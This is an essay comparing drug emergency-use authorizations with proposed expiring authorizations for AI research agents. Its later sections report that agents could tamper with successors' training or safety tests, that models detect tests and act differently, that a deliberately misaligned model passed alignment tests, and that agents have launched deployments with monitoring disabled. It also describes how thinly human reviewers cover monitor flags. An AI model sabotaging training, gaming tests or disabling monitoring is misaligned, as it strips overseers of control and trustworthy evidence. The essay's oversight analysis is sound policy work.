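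Some of the products under these declarations are in active use. FDA reissued the MERS test made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in June 2024 and amended a Zika test that February. In July 2024 the health secretary broadened the 2013 determination that justified the bird flu declaration from the H7N9 strain to any influenza A virus that might cause a pandemic. FDA authorized the first freeze-dried plasma in 2018 to give troops broader access while the agency worked toward approving it, but the plasma was still under an EUA eight years later.

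### The 2009 flu

The authorizations for the 2009 influenza pandemic ended much sooner, within about 14 months. Starting in April 2009, FDA authorized emergency use of antiviral drugs such as oseltamivir (Tamiflu), along with tests and respirators. All of these authorizations ended on 23 June 2010, when the public health emergency expired.

The pandemic was milder than officials had feared, which made it easier to end the authorizations. The law was also different then. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* (2010), a declaration ended after one year unless the health secretary renewed it. For a disease outbreak, the secretary first had to declare a public health emergency under section 319, and that declaration lapses after 90 days unless renewed. The flu authorizations therefore depended on officials renewing both declarations.

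In March 2013, Congress ended the one-year limit on declarations and the requirement for a formal public health emergency. A significant potential for an emergency is now enough, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Determinations to Support an Emergency Use Authorization*, a page from the health department's preparedness office. FDA can therefore authorize a product before an emergency occurs. The H7N9 declaration, the oldest in the table, came five weeks after the change.

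The old limit might not have ended these declarations, since the secretary could have renewed them every year, as European regulators did with Translarna's authorization. But the secretary would have had to sign each renewal and give a reason for it.

### Why revoking was quick and ending a declaration slow

When FDA revokes an EUA, it is judging one product, often after new evidence such as a failed trial or a variant that resists an antibody. When the health secretary ends a declaration, every product authorized under it loses its authorization, including the good ones. The secretary therefore has to be confident that patients can manage without any of them, and no event like a failed trial forces the decision.

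The secretary will also be blamed if a test runs short after a declaration ends, but hardly anyone outside the agencies notices when a declaration stays open five years too long. Revoking the worst products one by one further weakens the case for ending the declaration, because the remaining products draw few complaints.

FDA revokes emergency authorizations quickly only when someone sees a reason to hurry. In 2011 it issued two authorizations for handing out the antibiotic doxycycline in the event of an anthrax attack. Other legal arrangements made the main one unnecessary in 2016. Ten years later, FDA still wrote on its list that it "will" terminate both.

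### The case for keeping declarations open

*When Will the Emergency End?*, a post by Walsh and Blandon on a food and drug law blog, argues that a long declaration is not a bad thing, because it keeps emergency products in supply. This argument is most convincing for rare infections. Few Americans need an Ebola test, so a company is unlikely to earn back the cost of ordinary clearance and may struggle to find enough patients to study. But a hospital treating a feverish traveller from an outbreak needs a test that day. If the declaration had ended with the 2014 outbreak, only those of the eight authorized tests that had won ordinary clearance would have remained available.

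The secretary could declare a new emergency instead, and the dates in FDA's list show that authorizations can follow quickly. FDA authorized the first Ebola test the day after the 2014 Ebola declaration and the first H7N9 test three days after the H7N9 declaration. For Zika, nerve agents, battlefield bleeding and mpox, it authorized a product on the day of the declaration. But those products were already available. A company that can't sell a test between outbreaks may stop making it, and then FDA would have nothing to authorize under a new declaration.

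The argument against open-ended emergency declarations is that they let products stay on the market indefinitely under the "may be effective" standard. While a declaration is open, a company has no confirmatory trial to finish and no deadline to meet. A separate federal declaration can also shield it from liability for anything short of willful misconduct. Applying for ordinary approval costs money and may fail, so the company may well prefer to keep its emergency authorization.

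Some makers of Zika tests could have moved from emergency authorization to the ordinary route, by which FDA allowed four Zika antibody tests onto the market between May 2019 and June 2020. Most of the other tests on FDA's emergency list detect the virus's genetic material, so the four can't replace them. The CDC's test is an exception because it detects the same type of antibody as the four. FDA reissued its EUA in September 2023, although the law requires that there be no adequate, approved and available alternative. There may be a good explanation, such as the needs of public health laboratories, but no deadline required anyone to give one.

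The readiness argument is strong for tests that nobody would otherwise make, but weak for products with a large market, such as COVID-19 tests. It also doesn't require open-ended declarations. Under the one-year limit that Congress dropped in 2013, the secretary could have kept the Ebola tests available by renewing one declaration each year, and would have had to make a decision about COVID-19 devices long before 2026. Such a limit looks more useful in light of the newest declaration, which rests on the risk of attacks on American forces, including by firearms and explosives. It's hard to imagine a health secretary ever being able to say that this risk has ended.

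## What the drug record implies for expiring authorizations of AI research agents

An emergency declaration for medical products can stay open for a decade, but an official can end it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build their next models using AI research agents, which are AI systems that carry out AI research and development with little human direction, and they need no approval that an official could end. Several proposals would change this, and some borrow from drug regulation. The drug record suggests that an end date would do little unless someone outside the company decides whether to renew the permission, and the permission stops during any dispute.

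### How much of the research agents already do

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) distinguishes between doing AI research, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. Pistillo, Mengesha and their colleagues, who wrote it, work for Apollo Research, which tests AI companies' monitoring systems. Companies have handed most of the first task to AI agents. By November 2026 agents wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour.

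Agents also do most of the reviewing. Anthropic's AI monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts of agents' work, or roughly 100,000 a week. People read about 50 of those, which is about 0.0001% of all the transcripts, or less.

People still make the big decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. But the share of Anthropic's AI research that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so outsiders can't easily check these figures.

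Pistillo and colleagues fear that a company will hand its research to an agent without noticing that the agent has the wrong goals. The agent could then tamper with the training of its successor, or with the tests meant to catch the problem, and each generation would pass the fault to the next. Nobody has reported this happening, but they argue that it could happen with agents not much more capable than today's.

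### Proposals for approval and renewal

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) is a detailed plan for approval regulation, under which a company can't sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until it has convinced a regulator, through experiments, that the product is safe. It starts with the disaster that gave FDA much of its power. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The 1938 drug law made companies submit evidence of safety, but gave FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug.

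Salvador takes the burden of proof from this history, but models most of the scheme on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A company would need authorization before using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on requirements and experiments to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the company could deploy it and which safety measures had to continue. As outlined, the card has no end date, which would leave a certified model in much the same position as a drug with an ordinary approval.

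*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to a permission that needs renewing, though it starts from how computer systems grant access. An ordinary program can have fixed permissions because it does much the same thing each time. An agent makes its own plans, passes work to other agents and carries on as its surroundings change, so the reasons for trusting it may no longer hold. The paper therefore treats an agent's authority as reversible and requires current evidence to keep justifying it.

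Renewing an agent's authorization at very short intervals is a bit like the EU's annual renewal of conditional drug approvals. The EU's experience suggests a problem, because most renewals for conditionally approved cancer drugs came before there was much new evidence to judge. An agent could likewise keep its authority from one day to the next merely because nobody had seen it misbehave.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a different kind of time limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out his principles for legislation, including a rule that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop more capable ones. According to Freedom Bunker's mocking account of the essay,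 *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait.

The end date here applies to the restriction, not the authorization. If the agency hasn't objected by day 90, because it is short of staff or can't decide, the company can use the model for as long as it likes. The 1938 drug law had the same weakness, since a drug could go on sale unless FDA objected within 60 days.

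Under Amodei's checkpoint proposal, a company whose model reached a set level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before advancing or deploying it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that under the November version, regulators could block training or deployment if the safeguards fell short. Like FDA's review of a new drug, a checkpoint controls when use begins. It would need a companion rule for ending use if the evidence later turned out to be wrong.

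Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A ban avoids the problem of renewals, but someone would still have to judge which systems it covers, using the same imperfect tests.

### Limits in force at the end of November 2026

The laws that Pistillo and colleagues describe mostly require disclosure. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and reports, and companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised to share safety reports with its AI Office. Companies publish reports on individual models when they release the models, and these reports don't show how much of their research the companies have handed to agents.

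Bills in Congress would go further by creating emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act would give them to the commerce secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the homeland security secretary. These powers resemble the health secretary's power to suspend a drug over an imminent hazard. They would work only if an official saw the danger and was willing to act, and the drug record gives little reason to expect either.

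The other limits are the companies' own.

| Limit | Company | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models can't help develop future ones, except in safety work | Anthropic | 14 days after training |
| Delay to pretraining, the first main stage of building the next model | Anthropic | January 2027, unless Anthropic extends it |
| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | When Anthropic is better at flagging misuse |
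| Pause in training its most capable models, from September 2026 | OpenAI | When OpenAI is confident in its added safeguards |

Two of these have dates, and in both cases the company may do more once the date passes. None of them permits an agent to work only until a set date.

Anthropic's delay does seem to have set it back somewhat. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, and La Nación reports that it moved over 100 people from developing capabilities to safety and alignment work. But unlike drug companies, which have to negotiate their deadlines with a regulator, Anthropic sets its own. It became a listed company on 19 November, and its new shareholders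 may have views on how long such delays should last.

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, is the closest thing to an outside judge. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR reported in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Pistillo and colleagues point out that redactions hide most of the decisive evidence in METR's report, and that a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. METR can publish criticisms but has no power to stop anything.

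OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offers a starting point for safety standards that all developers could share. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a standard for reporting how much of their research companies have delegated to AI. Apollo sells this sort of expertise, but outsiders need such reports because they can't enforce an end date on delegation they can't see.

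### Matching the parts

The parts of accelerated approval have rough counterparts in AI research.

| Drug approval | AI research agents |
|---|---|
| Indication | One type of work, such as writing code or approving training runs |
| Surrogate endpoint | Results of tests before deployment |
| Clinical benefit | Useful work without sabotage or loss of human control |
| Confirmatory trial | Evidence from supervised use |
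| Patients already taking the drug | Teams and projects that rely on the agents |

Test results are used as a surrogate for an AI agent's good behaviour at work, just as tumour shrinkage is used as a surrogate for longer life. Both can mislead, but AI models, unlike tumours, increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one named "Hacker-Opus". The FDA stops listing a surrogate that later trials discredit, and by the same logic a test that Hacker-Opus can pass shouldn't support an authorization until someone has improved it.

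Supervised use is the obvious source of better evidence, but counting incidents isn't enough because people read so few of the transcripts. Anthropic's figures imply at least 50 million transcripts a week, so if one in a million contained sabotage, there would be about 50 cases a week. Even if the monitors flagged all 50, they would be mixed in with 100,000 other flags, and people who read 50 flagged transcripts a week at random would find a case about once every 40 weeks. The odds of finding one should be better in practice, since AI systems filter and summarize the flags before people choose what to read. But Anthropic has not tested the summarizing and human review extensively, so a year without a discovered incident would be only weak evidence that no sabotage had occurred.

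Planting flaws in agents' work would give a clearer answer. American airport screeners see images of fake weapons in their live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers already know. Pistillo and colleagues suggest doing the same with agents' work, for instance by inserting code with a hidden backdoor and measuring how often it gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has run such tests on the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published one on the human reviewers.

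This kind of test could produce a result in weeks, and a company could fail it. It measures the overseers more than the agent, because a trustworthy agent might have careless supervisors and a dangerous one might behave well until the stakes are high. Still, an authorization could reasonably depend on whether the company would notice if something went wrong.

An authorization is harder to end once a company relies on the agents, much as a drug is harder to withdraw once patients are taking it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. The gain from automating each further step also grows. If agents do 90 of a project's 100 equally long steps in almost no time, the project runs about ten times as fast, because only the ten human steps still take significant time. If agents take over five more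 steps, it runs about 20 times as fast. Returning those five steps to humans would halve the project's speed, even though they are only 5% of the work.

Companies usually gave up a failed cancer indication without contesting the withdrawal when they could still sell the drug for other uses. Separate authorizations for agents to write code, review it and approve training runs would similarly let a regulator end one without shutting down a company's research. The regulator should probably start with the approval of training runs, because agents do little of that today and few people would miss it.

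### One company in every role

In drug regulation, one organization makes the product, another judges it, and patients take it. But an AI company builds its research agents, decides whether they are safe enough, and depends on them for its own work. Covis, Intercept and Sarepta each concluded after a failed trial that their drug should stay on sale. An AI company judging its own agents would face at least as strong a temptation to keep using them.

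Outsiders may also learn of failures late. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which companies' models broke into other organizations' systems. Google disclosed in September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. A regulator that relied on such disclosures could renew an authorization without knowing about a failure four months earlier.

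Creating a regulator has its own risks. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued in remarks reposted by Freedom Bunker that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure, and that large companies with plenty of lawyers would end up writing the rules. The drug record gives him some support. Janet Woodcock's view of Exondys 51 prevailed over that of her own reviewers, and investors expected Sarepta's prospects to improve when FDA's leaders changed. Neither example shows that the company would be a better judge, but both are reasons to publish the evidence and set the test for renewal in advance, so that a change of officials matters less.

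### Use inside the company

The FDA's authority depends largely on the sale and shipment of drugs. In 1937 its inspectors could track down the 234 gallons of poisonous medicine that remained. But a company can use a research agent without selling it, and Salvador lists unsanctioned deployment, such as use inside the company, first among the obstacles to approval regulation.

Unlike a drug, an AI agent may resist the end of its authorization. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges there are "simple ways to disable monitoring". An agent's authorization would therefore need to end technically as well as legally, for example through passwords and computing access that stop working on the expiry date unless a person renews them.

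AI research agents are easier to regulate than drugs in one respect, because there are no pharmacies with leftover stock or doctors prescribing off-label. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began. The FDA's fastest decision in the cases above, on hydroxychloroquine, came ten days after the trial result.

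But stopping an agent doesn't undo its work. The code it wrote and the models it helped train stay in use. The closest parallel among drugs is Elevidys, whose infusion is also irreversible. If an agent fails its renewal, someone has to decide whether those models lose their authorization too. The agent may have tampered with their training, which is a good reason to suspend their authorization until the company has checked.

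### Seven to ten doublings

Drug evidence arrives slowly compared with AI progress. Accelerated approvals that converted to regular approval took a median of 3.2 years to do so, or 2.3 years for those granted since 2012. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. At that rate, they would double about 10 times in 3.2 years and about 7 times in 2.3 years.

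Researchers often measure an AI system's capability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. If that time started at one hour, it would reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks, after 2.3 years. After 3.2 years it would reach about 780 hours, more than four months of full-time work. The trend may not last, but even if capabilities doubled only every eight months, they would double three and a half to five times over the drug timetable.

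A confirmatory trial on that timetable would produce results about a system that the company had stopped using years before. A medicine stays the same molecule while researchers study it, so evidence from year three still applies to the drug on sale. With agents, each new model would need a new authorization, and regulators would have to decide how much of the evidence about the old model applied to it. Companies would have a strong incentive to call a new model a minor update to avoid that process.

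The same arithmetic applies to delays in ending an authorization. At the current pace, the 18 months that Translarna stayed on sale during the dispute over its renewal would cover four and a half doublings. An agent's authorization should therefore end on its expiry date even if the company appeals. During the appeal, the company could use an older system that is still authorized.

### Nobody goes untreated

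Patients made many drug withdrawals difficult, sometimes for good reasons. In 2016, for example, Duchenne muscular dystrophy had no approved treatment in the United States. If an AI research agent's authorization lapses, the company's research slows, but no patient immediately loses a treatment.

Slowing down AI research might leave someone without a treatment later. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years afterwards. This is the best argument against slowing down, but it applies much more directly to medical research than to agents that build the next AI model. Those agents can be paused without pausing medical research.

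Competition is likely to be the stronger pressure. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and if only one company stops using its agents, it may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Officials may find it harder to refuse an AI company that argues the country needs its agents than a drug company, which can defend a failed drug only by arguing that patients need it.

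The people at risk are also different. Patients who take an unproven drug can read the warnings and weigh the risk against their own disease. If a research agent escapes its company's control, the harm could fall on people who never agreed to the risk and got little from the agent's work. The case for putting the burden of proof on the company, as Japan does when a product's term runs out, is therefore stronger for research agents than for most drugs.

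Safety researchers use agents too, which is why Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day wait. Regulators could create a similar exemption, modeled on compassionate use, that lets a system with a lapsed authorization continue on named safety projects. The exemption would have to be narrow, since a method for making a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

### Setting the term

An end date should fall soon after the evidence is due. For drugs that usually meant years, but for agents, tests with planted flaws might take weeks, so a term of about four months would allow time for a test and a decision within one doubling. The company should have the supervision and the tests running before the authorization starts, as FDA now generally expects of confirmatory trials. It should also agree in advance what counts as failure. Otherwise it could look for a more favourable analysis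 afterwards, as Sarepta and Covis did.

A cap on extensions would also help. Japan added three years to HeartSheet's term because recruitment was slow, and an AI company that had fallen behind on its tests would surely ask for more time too. Australia's limit of two extensions is a better model, though regulators there have had little time to show whether they will stick to it.

Frequent renewals would create a lot of work for the people who decide them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, the backlog could last for years (about 100 weeks at that rate). Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August 2026, so regulators would have to authorize each model for a type of work rather than each running copy.

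Tired reviewers may also approve whatever reaches them. EMA's committee backed Ocaliva's renewal only a month before it concluded that the drug's trial hadn't shown a benefit. Pistillo and colleagues suggest slipping flawed proposals from agents into the decisions that companies reserve for people, and counting how many the approvers reject. A regulator could test its own staff the same way, with renewal applications that contain known faults. Reviewers who suspect a test will be more careful than usual, so the results would somewhat overstate how many faults they normally catch. If they still approved most of the faulty applications, the regulator would have reason to recheck their other renewals.
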